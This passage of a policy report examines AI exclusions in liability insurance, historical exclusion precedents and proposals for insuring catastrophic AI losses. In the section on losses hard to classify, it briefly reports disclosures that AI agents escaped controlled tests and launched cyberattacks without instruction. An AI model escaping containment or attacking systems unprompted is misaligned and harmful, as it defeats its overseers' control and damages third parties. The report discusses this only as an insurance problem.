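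Other insurers tie the exclusion more closely to the policyholder. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a clause that excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. The table compares this clause with the other two.

| Wording | Kind of AI | Whose AI | Connection to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO's forms | Generative | Not specified | "Arising out of" |
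| Berkley's exclusion | Any | Anyone's | Based on actual or alleged use |
| Clause quoted by Dubose and Van Houten | Generative | The policyholder's | "In any way involving" actual or alleged use |

The last clause would not apply to the customer who used their own phone, but it requires the loosest connection to generative AI of the three. A lawsuit about a bad merger might "involve" generative AI if someone had used it to summarize the contracts.

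These clauses are spreading beyond the policies Berkley had in mind. Big I's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* reports broad exclusions in employment and crime policies, but found that cyber insurers were still covering AI-related attacks, such as a fake video of a finance chief approving a transfer. Some filings now classify autonomous agents, AI systems that can act on their own inside a company's computers, as generative AI. A presenter quoted in Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* warned that such wording could become "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role".

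It is harder to establish which other insurers have adopted absolute exclusions. Rosanes reported in September 2026 that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed AI exclusions by April. But that list combines insurers that filed ISO's forms with those that filed their own equivalents, so it does not show that Chubb or Travelers, for instance, has copied Berkley's clause.

### What 2,369 filings show

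The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, which searched state insurance filings through July 31, 2026. It found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 (58%) were already in force. Nearly all 4,078 records were for types of policy that contractors and other small businesses commonly buy. Insurers began filing a month after ISO published its forms, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026.

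The count of 2,369 measures permissions to use an exclusion, not policies that contain one. Each record covers one state, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states would presumably appear at least 40 times. The insurer might then attach the form to every policy, only to software companies' policies, or to none. The September article's headline claim that the exclusion is on "thousands of CGL policies" may well be right, but the count cannot prove it.

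The count also leaves out some exclusions because "surplus lines" insurers, which take risks that ordinary licensed insurers decline, generally do not have to file their forms with the states. Big I reported that some of them had started using AI exclusions before ISO's forms took effect.

Trades Coverage sells insurance to contractors, so it benefits if they worry about gaps in their cover. But its figures fit the accounts of people familiar with the forms. Verisk's Joe Lam told Jergler in July that insurers were showing a lot of interest in the forms but that he did not know how many had adopted them. Alana McMullin, the insurance lawyer, said that would not be clear until more policies came up for renewal.

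In September 2026, a think-tank's report found that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use ISO's exclusions immediately, but that early forecast now looks too high.

### Regulators and courts

State regulators have let many of the exclusions take effect. No state appears to have publicly refused them, whereas California and New York refused the terrorism exclusion in 2001. This does not necessarily mean that regulators endorse the exclusions, because some states let insurers use a form as soon as they have filed it. The forms are also optional, so regulators can expect businesses to find some policies without them.

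Regulators should perhaps look closely at how insurers explain the new exclusions. PropertyCasualty360 writes that ISO's standard policies were never written with harm from generative AI in mind and that the exclusion forms "clarify this intent". It also says that adding one of these forms to a policy will generally reduce cover, because the policy did not exclude the risk before. Insurers also called their 1970 pollution clause a clarification, and New Jersey's courts later held them to that description.

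No court appears to have ruled on any of the new AI exclusions as of early December 2026, and Lyons still describes the disputes as yet to come. In an occurrence policy, a new exclusion affects only injuries that happen after the policy starts. Someone hurt by a chatbot's advice in 2025 would sue a business whose policy for that year probably did not mention AI. For an injury in 2026, there has been little time for the injured person to sue, the insurer to refuse coverage and a second lawsuit to follow over that refusal.

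McMullin told Carrier Management that the first disputes might come from D&O and E&O policies. Most AI lawsuits so far have concerned copyright, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and what companies told their shareholders, and few have involved physical injury. Most D&O and E&O policies are claims-made, so an exclusion added in 2026 can remove cover for work a firm did in 2024 if the client sues after the new policy starts.

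### Insurers that still cover AI

Some insurers now exclude AI, some have policies that do not mention it, and a few sell cover specifically for it. A policy that does not mention AI often favors the policyholder, at least for now. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, lists older policies that may still pay. A directors and officers (D&O) policy might respond to a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about a company's AI, and a cyber or property policy might replace income lost when an AI logistics system fails. The policyholder would still have to argue each claim, because insurers did not write those policies with AI in mind.

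Testudo designed its policy for companies that use AI bought from someone else, such as the hardware store with its chatbot. The claims-made policy, sold through Lloyd's, covers injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement, leaks of private data and financial losses caused by AI errors. That would replace most of the cover that CG 40 47 removes. Armilla, another start-up working with Lloyd's, and the reinsurer Munich Re also sell AI cover.

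Big I's description of the Testudo policy doesn't give the dollar limit, which determines how much protection the store has. If the AI policy pays up to $250,000, the customer with the $600,000 claim would have to collect the other $350,000 from the store, even if the store's CGL limit is $1 million.

Rosanes also noted in August that no "admitted" product filled the gap. An admitted insurer has a state license and files its forms and prices, and a state fund pays at least part of its customers' claims if it fails. State funds generally don't protect customers of Lloyd's and other surplus lines insurers. Rosanes sees this as a difference from cyber risk, because businesses could already buy standalone cyber insurance when ISO excluded that risk from the CGL policy. Lyons's comparison with cyber insurance may still prove right, but small businesses that rely on a standard package have fewer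 choices in the meantime.

A shortage of cover could also slow the use of AI. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurance could speed up AI adoption if the government helped the market develop.

### The case for broad exclusions and Marsh's objection

Verisk argues for the forms on the grounds that an insurer should not have to carry a risk it has never priced. Lam told Jergler that AI creates "new exposures that were never contemplated before", and that insurers need to agree to take a risk for the premium they collect. Underwriters can use the forms to exclude all generative AI claims or only advertising claims, or they can leave the policy unchanged. Lam expects this choice to keep some underwriters from leaving the market.

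John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, told investors in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He also said there had been "very limited claim activity to date" and that Marsh wanted to understand how AI risks add up across many policies. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance for businesses, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad and easy to explain.

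Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued more convincingly that much AI risk is an old risk in a new form, and that it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of a loss. Insurers can price falls from ladders, for example, using decades of claims. A chatbot's bad advice might make such falls slightly more common, but insurers could cover that by raising prices slightly. Studer put risks that expose gaps in existing policies in a second category, and was not certain whether any risk is unique to AI.

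Big I cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that 95% of US companies use generative AI. If that is even roughly right, an exclusion that applies even to losses loosely connected to AI could threaten part of almost every business's cover. Studer's point is therefore hard to rebut for everyday losses. But it doesn't account for the possibility that a single fault could produce thousands of ordinary claims at once, which is the better reason for insurers to worry.

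### Everyday losses and catastrophes

Verisk's slides on generative AI list "possible systemic liability risk" alongside flaws in the technology and its use by criminals. If 500 hardware stores used the same chatbot, and it gave the same wrong answer about a ladder that led to one customer being hurt at each store, an insurer covering all 500 could face $300 million of claims from one mistake. The insurer could not have predicted this from its past claims, which would show only separate falls.

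However, the exclusions apply equally to that event and to a single fall. ISO's terrorism forms applied only above a threshold, such as $25 million of insured damage, so most small attacks stayed covered. None of the AI wordings described here has a threshold. They exclude both the $600,000 claim and the $300 million one, and would also exclude claims from a much worse disaster, such as an AI system shutting down hospitals across a country.

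No insurer appears to have filed an AI exclusion that applies only to catastrophes. The exclusion of everyday claims matters far more to the hardware store than the exclusion of catastrophic ones, because its $1 million policy would be of little use in a catastrophe anyway, though the opposite may be true for its insurer.

Some losses are hard to place in either group. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI agents escaped from controlled tests and carried out cyberattacks on companies without being told to, Saini reports. The attacked companies might expect their own cyber policies to cover the disruption. But insurers wrote many policy definitions before software could launch an attack without instructions, and experts told Saini that it is difficult to know how those definitions apply to rogue agents.

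### Frontier developers' own insurance

The companies that build the most capable AI models have fewer insurance options than the businesses that use them. Testudo declines to insure developers or businesses that customize a developer's model to make their own product, reasoning that they already have errors and omissions (E&O) policies for technology companies. That reasoning holds only while those policies don't exclude AI. Berkley's exclusion lists "development", so an E&O policy that contained it would give an AI developer almost no coverage.

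Anthropic filed a registration statement on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. It warned that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer", and possibly not the whole industry, might have enough capacity to cover the harm (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It added that insurers might also lack the expertise to do so (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026), and that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

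Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to list every danger their lawyers can think of. The warnings do not show how much insurance Anthropic has, or that any insurer has turned it down.

Anthropic's copyright settlement is firmer evidence. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The lawsuit was commercial and involved no physical harm. Sellers also reports that Anthropic's directors and officers (D&O) insurance is getting more expensive and that the company has given uncapped indemnities, promising to reimburse others for their losses with no upper limit. If one failure harmed many of those parties at once, Anthropic would owe all of them whether or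 not it had insurance.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside money from its investors to pay claims and had discussed creating its own insurance company.

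## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the six exclusions. The approval rate and policy limit for AI come from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which Trout wrote with insurers, brokers and academics.

| Exclusion | Before or after a great loss | Who moved first | Regulators | Courts | What replaced the cover | How soon, and at what limit |
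|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents, 1958 | Before | Insurers | Approved it almost everywhere | Hardly tested it | Pool policies and a federal guarantee | Already on sale; $60 million plus $500 million |
| Pollution, 1970 and 1986 | After oil spills, then after Superfund | Insurers in 1970; an insurer and reinsurers in the 1980s | Mostly approved both versions | Split over slow leaks and indoor fumes | Specialist policies | Scarce into the 1990s; about $12.5 million a year from the main insurer in 1987 |
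| Terrorism, 2001–02 | After | Reinsurers | 45 states approved it; California and New York refused | Hardly tested it | Cover that insurers must offer, with a federal backstop | 14 months after the attacks; $100 billion a year for the whole program |
| Viruses, 2006 | After SARS, before COVID-19 | ISO | Let it spread to most property policies | Mostly enforced it | Emergency federal aid | No general replacement by December 2026 |
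| State-backed cyberattacks, 2021–23 | After NotPetya | Lloyd's and its insurers | Britain's pressed for clear wording | Rejected the old war clause; have not tested the new ones | Separate cyber war policies | About three years; capped |
| AI, since 2025 | Before | Insurers and ISO | Approved over 80% of forms | No rulings yet | Specialist AI policies | Already on sale; up to $50 million |

### Exclusions before and after losses

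Insurers usually exclude a risk after a large loss or a scare, but the nuclear exclusion took effect before the pools had paid a claim. By 1959, Butler knew of only two incidents, in which small quantities of fairly harmless material had gone missing.

AI exclusions also came before a great loss, though NotPetya had recently taught insurers what silent cover could cost them.

Some losses don't lead to exclusions. Trout notes that before 2001, terrorist attacks in the United States and elsewhere cost hundreds of millions of dollars without much reaction from American insurers. According to GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002), insurers withdrew after September 11 because they believed nobody could estimate how often attacks would happen or how much they would cost. That was just as true in 2000, when insurers included terrorism cover for free. By 2002 they had seen a $32.5 billion loss, and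 their reinsurers were withdrawing.

In each of the early exclusions, something made insurers think about the worst case. For nuclear power, it was a government estimate of $7 billion in damage and customers' requests for coverage limits of up to $100 million.

### What reinsurers do

Reinsurers started the terrorism exclusion and pressed for the 1986 pollution exclusion, although Hartford, an insurer, had gone to them for help with pollution. Insurers acted first on the nuclear exclusion, and Butler reports that reinsurers began adding it to all their treaties "as soon as the primary market acted". ISO wrote the virus and AI forms, and British regulators and Lloyd's pushed for the cyber clauses.

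Reinsurers seem to matter more to how widely an exclusion spreads. An insurer that sold policies without the nuclear or terrorism exclusion would probably have had to bear the whole loss itself. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that within ten weeks of September 11, insurers had asked every state for at least one terrorism exclusion, and that some requests were for home, car and life insurance. A GAO official quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Lack Of Terrorism Cover Lamented* (2002) described the risk as moving from reinsurers to insurers and then to policyholders.

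By contrast, Cincinnati usually sold property policies without a virus exclusion, which would have been difficult if its reinsurers had insisted on one.

### How courts read broad clauses

Courts tend to apply an exclusion to the losses insurers wrote it for and to resist extending it to others. Judges applied war clauses to the sinking of the Lusitania but not to the NotPetya cyberattack. The Illinois court refused to apply the pollution exclusion to furnace fumes but accepted that the exclusion applied to industrial pollution.

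Only the pollution, virus and war clauses have produced enough rulings to test this, and the pollution rulings fit it imperfectly. Because insurers had misled regulators, New Jersey's supreme court refused to enforce the 1970 clause against many slow leaks, the losses it most plainly excluded. In 1994, by contrast, a Maryland appeals court applied the 1986 clause to a claim over a blocked apartment chimney.

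A clause that names the risk is harder to dispute, but the rest of the policy can matter as much. Insurers won most COVID-19 cases even without a virus exclusion, because judges found no physical loss. Insurers also won against the telephone company GTE, which had spent $381 million to stop its computers from misreading the year 2000. A federal court in New Jersey ruled for its five property insurers in 2003, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Dodge $381M Y2K Bullet* (2003). They relied on ordinary exclusions for design defects and "inherent vice", a thing's own tendency to fail.

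### How private cover returns

Private insurers sell some replacement for the excluded cover in every case except pandemics, but usually with low limits. The nuclear pools originally offered $60 million of cover, less than 1% of the government's worst-case estimate. The largest AI policies have limits equal to about 3% of what Anthropic agreed to pay in one copyright settlement. Trout and colleagues think that AI limits are 10 to 100 times too low for the largest businesses, and that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they cooperated on standards and data.

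Limits can stay low even when the business is profitable. McClure (1972), in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*, found that the nuclear property pools had made a substantial profit. The insurers still opposed any price cut because many of their policies had limits of $100 million, and one accident could have cost more than twice all the premiums they had earned in 13 years. Thirteen good years provide little evidence about the risk of an accident that might happen once in several hundred years.

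After excluding pollution and cyber risks, insurers returned to both with separate policies on stricter terms. These cases suggest that exclusions are not always a market exit "with no clear path to re-entry", as Trout and colleagues call them. Insurers also restored a little pollution cover inside ordinary policies. An optional endorsement described in PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial General Liability Endorsements* (2008) covers pollutants that the policy lists by name, if the policyholder uses them in its work. For example, a company that cleans swimming pools could list chlorine.

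Insurers have not voluntarily dropped any of the six exclusions from their ordinary policies. Only Congress has overridden one, the terrorism exclusion, and only for as long as the federal program lasts. When that program briefly lapsed at the start of 2015, exclusions that insurers had already filed took effect automatically and without notice, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The senator was arguing for an extension, but the account is consistent with how insurers wrote their policies.

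### When the government steps in

Congress created a public backstop for nuclear accidents and terrorism, but not for pollution or pandemics. It created the nuclear backstop, through the Price-Anderson Act, six months before insurers introduced their nuclear exclusion. Terrorism is therefore the only case in which insurers excluded a risk and the government then took on part of it.

The cases differ in whether the activity would have stopped without insurance. Power companies would not build reactors without liability protection, and lenders would not finance large buildings without terrorism cover. Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) still gives stalled construction as the reason for the 2002 law, although the evidence that the stall damaged the wider economy is mixed. Factories kept running without pollution cover,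 and restaurants had operated without pandemic cover for years before 2020. Hazardous waste sites had to prove they could pay claims, but the EPA let them use their own assets as proof.

It also helps if the buyers who most need the cover are few and organized. An insurer normally cannot spread risk among a few customers, but American Nuclear Insurers explains that a pool solves this by spreading a small number of sites over many insurers. A small group of buyers can also agree on a plan and lobby for it. Reactor owners could share one another's accident costs because they ran similar plants under the same regulator. The owners of large city buildings had their own lobby in Washington. By contrast, more than 100,000 companies handled hazardous substances, and when the waste industry tried to insure itself, large and small companies could not agree on what each should pay.

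The government also needs a way to recover the money slowly. Reactor owners would pay for a large accident in yearly installments, and commercial policyholders would repay the terrorism program through a surcharge. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* presents this repayment as a protection for taxpayers.

A rough calculation shows why the same method would fail in a pandemic. Terrorism premiums average $2.8 billion a year and make up 1% to 2% of what businesses pay for the kinds of policy in the program, so those policies bring in very roughly $200 billion a year. A 3% surcharge would raise $6 billion a year. At that rate, repaying the whole insured cost of September 11, $59 billion in 2024 dollars, would take about ten years. Repaying two months of small businesses' losses in 2020, at the insurers' upper estimate of $431 billion a month, would take more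 than 140 years.

This does not explain the lack of a backstop for pollution. GAO estimated that Superfund cleanups would cost $80 billion, but the work would take decades, so the government could have spread the cost. Congress chose instead to bill the polluters, many of whom were still in business.

A simpler explanation is that Congress acts when insurers ask it to. Insurers supported a government guarantee in 1957 and asked for one in 2001, but opposed the main pandemic bill in 2020. Two cases with a backstop and two without are too few to show which of these explanations matters most.

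### What the six cases leave out

The six cases are not independent, because ISO drafted most of the American forms and its drafters learned from earlier disputes. They wrote the virus exclusion partly because courts had narrowed the pollution exclusion. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States, which may not be typical. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2001) described programs in the United States and other countries that made insurance available for risks the private market had not covered.

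The cases also share a selection problem, since each is included only because insurers adopted an exclusion that spread. Together they will make it seem that insurers always exclude a feared new risk. The list leaves out risks that insurers kept covering, such as satellites, and exclusions that failed to spread or stopped mattering.

### The year-2000 exclusions

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Nobody knew how many systems would fail on January 1, 2000. James (2025), in *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance*, recalls estimates of $1 trillion for claims, lawsuits and other expenses, when the American property and liability insurance industry was worth less than $400 billion. James, who owned an insurance agency at the time, adds that insurers had no past data.

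ISO and other drafting bodies wrote standard exclusions. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Law Bulletin* reports that most states approved ISO's property form, which excluded losses from other companies' computers as well as the policyholder's own. ISO also let insurers sell back some of the excluded liability cover.

Some regulators resisted Year 2000 exclusions more than they had resisted pollution exclusions. Texas would not let insurers add the liability exclusion to every policy, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Year 2000 Coverage and Endorsements* (1998). To use it for shops, hotels, churches or schools, an insurer had to show why a particular type of business or customer was risky. In Missouri, Schulte warned in *Year 2000 (Y2K) Coverage and Endorsements* (1999) that indiscriminate use of exclusions might be unfair discrimination. The state also asked insurers to warn customers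 60 days before renewal and to report data on their exclusions and losses twice a year.

Affirmative cover appeared before the danger arrived. AIG began selling it in early 1997, at premiums that could reach 80% of the limit, with refunds if losses were low. James knew of one company, Fidelity, that paid $75 million for $100 million of cover. The insurer could lose at most $25 million on that policy, so it was closer to a savings plan than to ordinary insurance. AIG withdrew the product in 1998 because it attracted the wrong customers, whom one of its executives described as "desperate people."

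The Y2K disaster that insurers had excluded did not happen. In February 2000 the rating agency Standard & Poor's found no widespread damage to insurers and very few claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Y2K Bug Had Less Impact Than Expected* (2000). Businesses and governments had spent about $200 billion worldwide on repairs. The exclusions may have given some of them another reason to do the work, but nobody can separate that effect from the fear that their own computers would fail.

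Missouri withdrew its guidance that October, but the exclusions remained in use. PropertyCasualty360's *Date Recognition* (2004) warned that some insurers might still add them to policies for company directors. ISO issued a January 2006 edition of a small-business form, *Year 2000 Computer-Related and Other Electronic Problems* (2004). Merck's property policies still excluded date failures when NotPetya struck in 2017. Even in this case, the wording long outlasted the danger, because insurers had little reason to remove a clause that no longer cost their customers anything.

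### Exclusions that did not spread

Nanotechnology is a better example of an exclusion that failed. *Insurance Company Will Exclude Nanotubes And Nanotechnology From Coverage* (Bergeson, 2008) reported that one insurer, Continental Western, planned to stop covering any injury from "nanotubes or nanotechnology in any form" from November 2008. The company called the risks "unknown and unknowable" and noted that carbon nanotubes look like asbestos fibers. Its announcement later disappeared from its website, according to the Foresight Institute's *Insurance industry looking for more data on nanotechnology risks*. *Evolving Insurance Coverage for Nanotechnology Risks* (Gallozzi and Fischette, 2016) found that such exclusions had not become widespread. Most policies did not mention nanotechnology, so any cover for it was silent.

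Life insurers have gone further and dropped exclusions they once used routinely. Fox Business' *When Your Life Insurance Policy Won't Pay* lists flying, scuba diving and HIV among the causes of death that policies commonly excluded. These deaths mostly happen one at a time, so insurers could learn what they cost without risking ruin. Learning this safely is much harder for a nuclear accident or a pandemic.

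### Recognized and unconsidered risks

Trout distinguishes instead between risks that insurers recognize but cannot quantify and risks they never considered. After studying insurers' record on nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks, Trout concludes that they price the recognized risks competently and fail badly on the others. The recognized risks include reactor accidents, large cyberattacks and, for life insurers, pandemic deaths. Those they never considered include terrorism on the scale of September 11 and the business closures of 2020.

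There is little evidence that insurers priced these risks well. Trout treats a loss ratio below 40% as a sign that an insurer may be charging too much. Cyber insurers' ratio was 32.4% in the year of NotPetya. The nuclear liability pools' total losses over their first eleven years were less than 4% of their annual premiums by 1968. But low ratios are normal for a rare catastrophe that has not happened yet, so they cannot show whether the price was right or too high.

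It is also hard to say which risks insurers had never considered. Insurers knew about the risk of terrorism from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing but chose not to charge for it. Trout classes property insurers' pandemic losses as unconsidered, but ISO had predicted such claims in 2006 and written an exclusion to avoid them. The label fits British insurers better, because they covered disease with a local outbreak in mind. It also fits pollution, which Trout did not study. Insurers knew that factories polluted and sold cover for it, but did not foresee a law that would make their customers pay for decades of old waste.

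In most of these cases insurers were familiar with events such as a small bombing, a local outbreak or a single hacked company, but had not thought of a version that would hit many policyholders at once or change how much old policies cost them.

Trout's distinction helps explain why a disaster surprises some insurers more than others. NotPetya surprised property insurers far more than it did the cyber insurers that had named and priced the risk. The distinction is less useful for predicting exclusions, because an insurer that recognizes a risk may either price it or refuse it. Insurers recognized nuclear accidents, the year-2000 problem and AI as risks, and moved to exclude all three before a great loss occurred.

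Insurers already recognize AI risk, including the risk that many customers suffer losses together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one company. They could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that caused losses at many companies at once, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026).

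## What the precedents predict for catastrophic AI risk

Most lawsuits against AI companies so far have concerned issues such as copyright and privacy. A catastrophe would hurt many people who had never used the product. For example, an AI agent might disable hospitals' computers across a country, or a model might help someone make a dangerous virus, and the victims might sue the developer. One Illinois bill, SB 3444, sets the threshold for such a catastrophe at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

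It is unclear whether the developer would have to pay. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but few precedents settle who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer must be, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The business that deployed the agent also shapes its behavior and might share the blame. This uncertainty also affects insurance, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), researchers told California's AI advisers that insurance "likely will not work without liability".

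The older cases suggest several possible futures. Frontier developers could end up with an insurance pool and a federal guarantee, as reactor owners did. They could face exclusions, small specialist policies and long lawsuits, as polluters did. Or Congress could create a backstop after a disaster, as it did for terrorism.

### Cover that older clauses already remove

Much of this loss would be uninsured even without AI exclusions. Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that developers' existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The table also lists two older exclusions that insurers could try to use.

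| What the AI system does | Clause that could remove the cover |
|---|---|
| Carries out a government's cyberattack | War |
| Shuts down a power grid | Critical infrastructure |
| Helps someone build a radioactive bomb | Nuclear |
| Helps someone release a virus | Communicable disease |
| Causes a chemical plant to leak | Total pollution exclusion |
| Gives millions of people the same bad medical advice | None of these |

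Courts might refuse to apply some of these clauses, just as judges refused to treat NotPetya as war, but the policy limit would still apply. If a developer had $300 million of cover, the most that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025, and one failure injured 10,000 people, the insurance would provide $30,000 for each of them. Suing separately would not increase the total, because insurers usually apply one limit to all the lawsuits that follow from the same mistake.

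### What private insurers could pay

The largest property and liability policies, such as those for airlines, pay up to a few billion dollars. Trout estimates that the biggest corporations can combine policies to get at most about $20 billion of coverage. American property and liability insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which is the money left after setting aside what they expect to owe. That surplus also has to support every home, car and business policy in the country, and Trout roughly estimates that the limits on those policies total $30 trillion to $45 trillion.

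In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills one million people. Twenty billion dollars would provide $20,000 for each death. The industry's whole surplus would provide $1.1 million for each but leave nothing to cover that year's hurricanes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than 14 times the surplus.

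AI developers cannot get anywhere near $20 billion of cover. Trout asked insurers what they would do if the law required catastrophic AI cover. A few might sell limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, at 6% to 10% of the limit per year, but Trout expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. A reactor owner would pay less than $700,000 a year for the same amount of cover at the average rate for single-reactor sites in 2025.

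That difference partly reflects decades of experience with reactors. Allen cites a 2025 assessment in which generative AI failed outright on three parts of a standard nine-part test of insurability: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much insurers can learn about their customers' systems.

### The pollution path

If AI follows the same path as pollution, insurers will exclude the risk from ordinary policies, specialists will sell back a small part of the cover, and courts will spend years deciding what the wording of older policies meant. Much of this is already happening. Insurers have filed AI exclusions in nearly every state, and the largest specialist policies pay no more than $50 million.

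An AI catastrophe would probably lead to two rounds of litigation. Victims would first have to establish whether the developer, the business using the model or both were responsible. The developer would then have to argue with its insurers over the meaning of phrases such as "arising out of". If the dispute over "sudden and accidental" is any guide, courts in different states would disagree.

The comparison may be too optimistic for victims, however. Polluters could claim on decades-old occurrence policies for Superfund cleanups because the damage had begun years earlier. But if a model released in 2025 first injures someone in 2030, the developer would have to claim on its 2030 occurrence policy, which may well exclude AI. A claims-made policy from 2025 would not help either, because nobody would have sued by then. AI developers therefore have no large stock of old policies to cover future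 accidents.

Insurers could still return to covering catastrophic AI risk, as they did with pollution. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) predicts that AI may shrink traditional business such as car insurance while creating demand for cover of AI agents and cyberattacks, which would give insurers a reason to learn the new market. But pollution insurers returned with low limits and strict terms, and similar cover for AI would do little for victims of a catastrophe.

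### The terrorism path

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how AI insurance could instead follow the path of terrorism insurance. Insurers currently have unpriced, silent exposure to AI disasters. After one large loss, they might all exclude AI at once, businesses might stop projects they could no longer insure, and the government might have to step in.

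Insurers have already started excluding AI, which complicates this forecast. Congress acted in 2002 partly because insurers had just paid $32.5 billion and were asking for help. If AI exclusions are widespread before a disaster, insurers will lose much less and have less reason to lobby for a backstop. The aftermath might then look more like 2020, when Congress sent businesses emergency money and insurers opposed the main proposal for a permanent scheme. Workers' compensation is a partial exception, because it generally covers injuries at work whatever their cause, and insurers would want help with those losses.

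Pressure could also come from developers' customers. Allen compares insurance to a choke point. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply because nearly all major oil ports refused uninsured ships. Large businesses similarly expect an AI developer to have general liability and cyber policies before they buy from it, according to Trout, but they don't usually ask whether those policies cover a catastrophe. If they began to ask after a disaster, developers would need a backstop as badly as the owners of large buildings did in 2002, and there are few enough developers to organize quickly.

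Allen does not want to wait for that and proposes that Congress prepare a federal layer for catastrophic AI losses in advance but phase it in. The first step would be a national database of AI incidents, modeled on the system aviation workers use to report safety problems, because insurers cannot price a federal scheme's lower layers without data.

### The nuclear path

Cristian Trout has written the most detailed plans for copying nuclear insurance. Trout's employer insures AI risks, but did not fund the research.

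In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a special legal rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused a catastrophe. Victims would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. Only the developer would be liable, so insurers would not have to set aside money for its suppliers and customers as well. The law would require the developer to buy insurance and would cap its liability well above what it could pay on its own. Trout suggests that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion, about 12 times the current cap for nuclear accidents, would make developers do less without making them more careful.

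Private insurers could supply only a small part of $200 billion. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government guarantee for the uninsurable part, with fees that rise with the risk. The terrorism program, by contrast, charges insurers nothing in advance. The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers, and scoring their answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict other people's, and they are rewarded for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. The method works only if respondents don't coordinate, which may be hard to ensure when some of them work for the companies that will pay the fees.

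Trout's argument for compulsory insurance had changed by 2025. The earlier papers stressed that developers could not pay for a catastrophe, so they had too little reason to prevent one. The later work found that the largest developers could probably pay $20 billion, and that other problems mattered more. Developers race for market share, for example, and competitors benefit from any safety research that one of them funds. One bad accident could also damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island damaged the nuclear industry. Trout doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

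Trout then compared two versions of an insurance requirement and argued strongly for the second.

| | Broad requirement | Narrow requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many risks, mostly small ones | Named catastrophes |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for infrastructure failure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
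| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| A developer's own captive insurer | Allowed | Not allowed |

A captive is an insurance company that covers only its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and Trout thinks they would use them to meet a broad insurance requirement without any outsider checking their safety.

No commercial market exists for the $2 billion policies, so Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If they refused, the government could threaten to make insurance companies sell the cover through a joint pool. Federal law already exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, but not from the rule against boycotts, which the states used to sue Hartford and the reinsurers. An AI mutual therefore could not arbitrarily shut out a rival developer.

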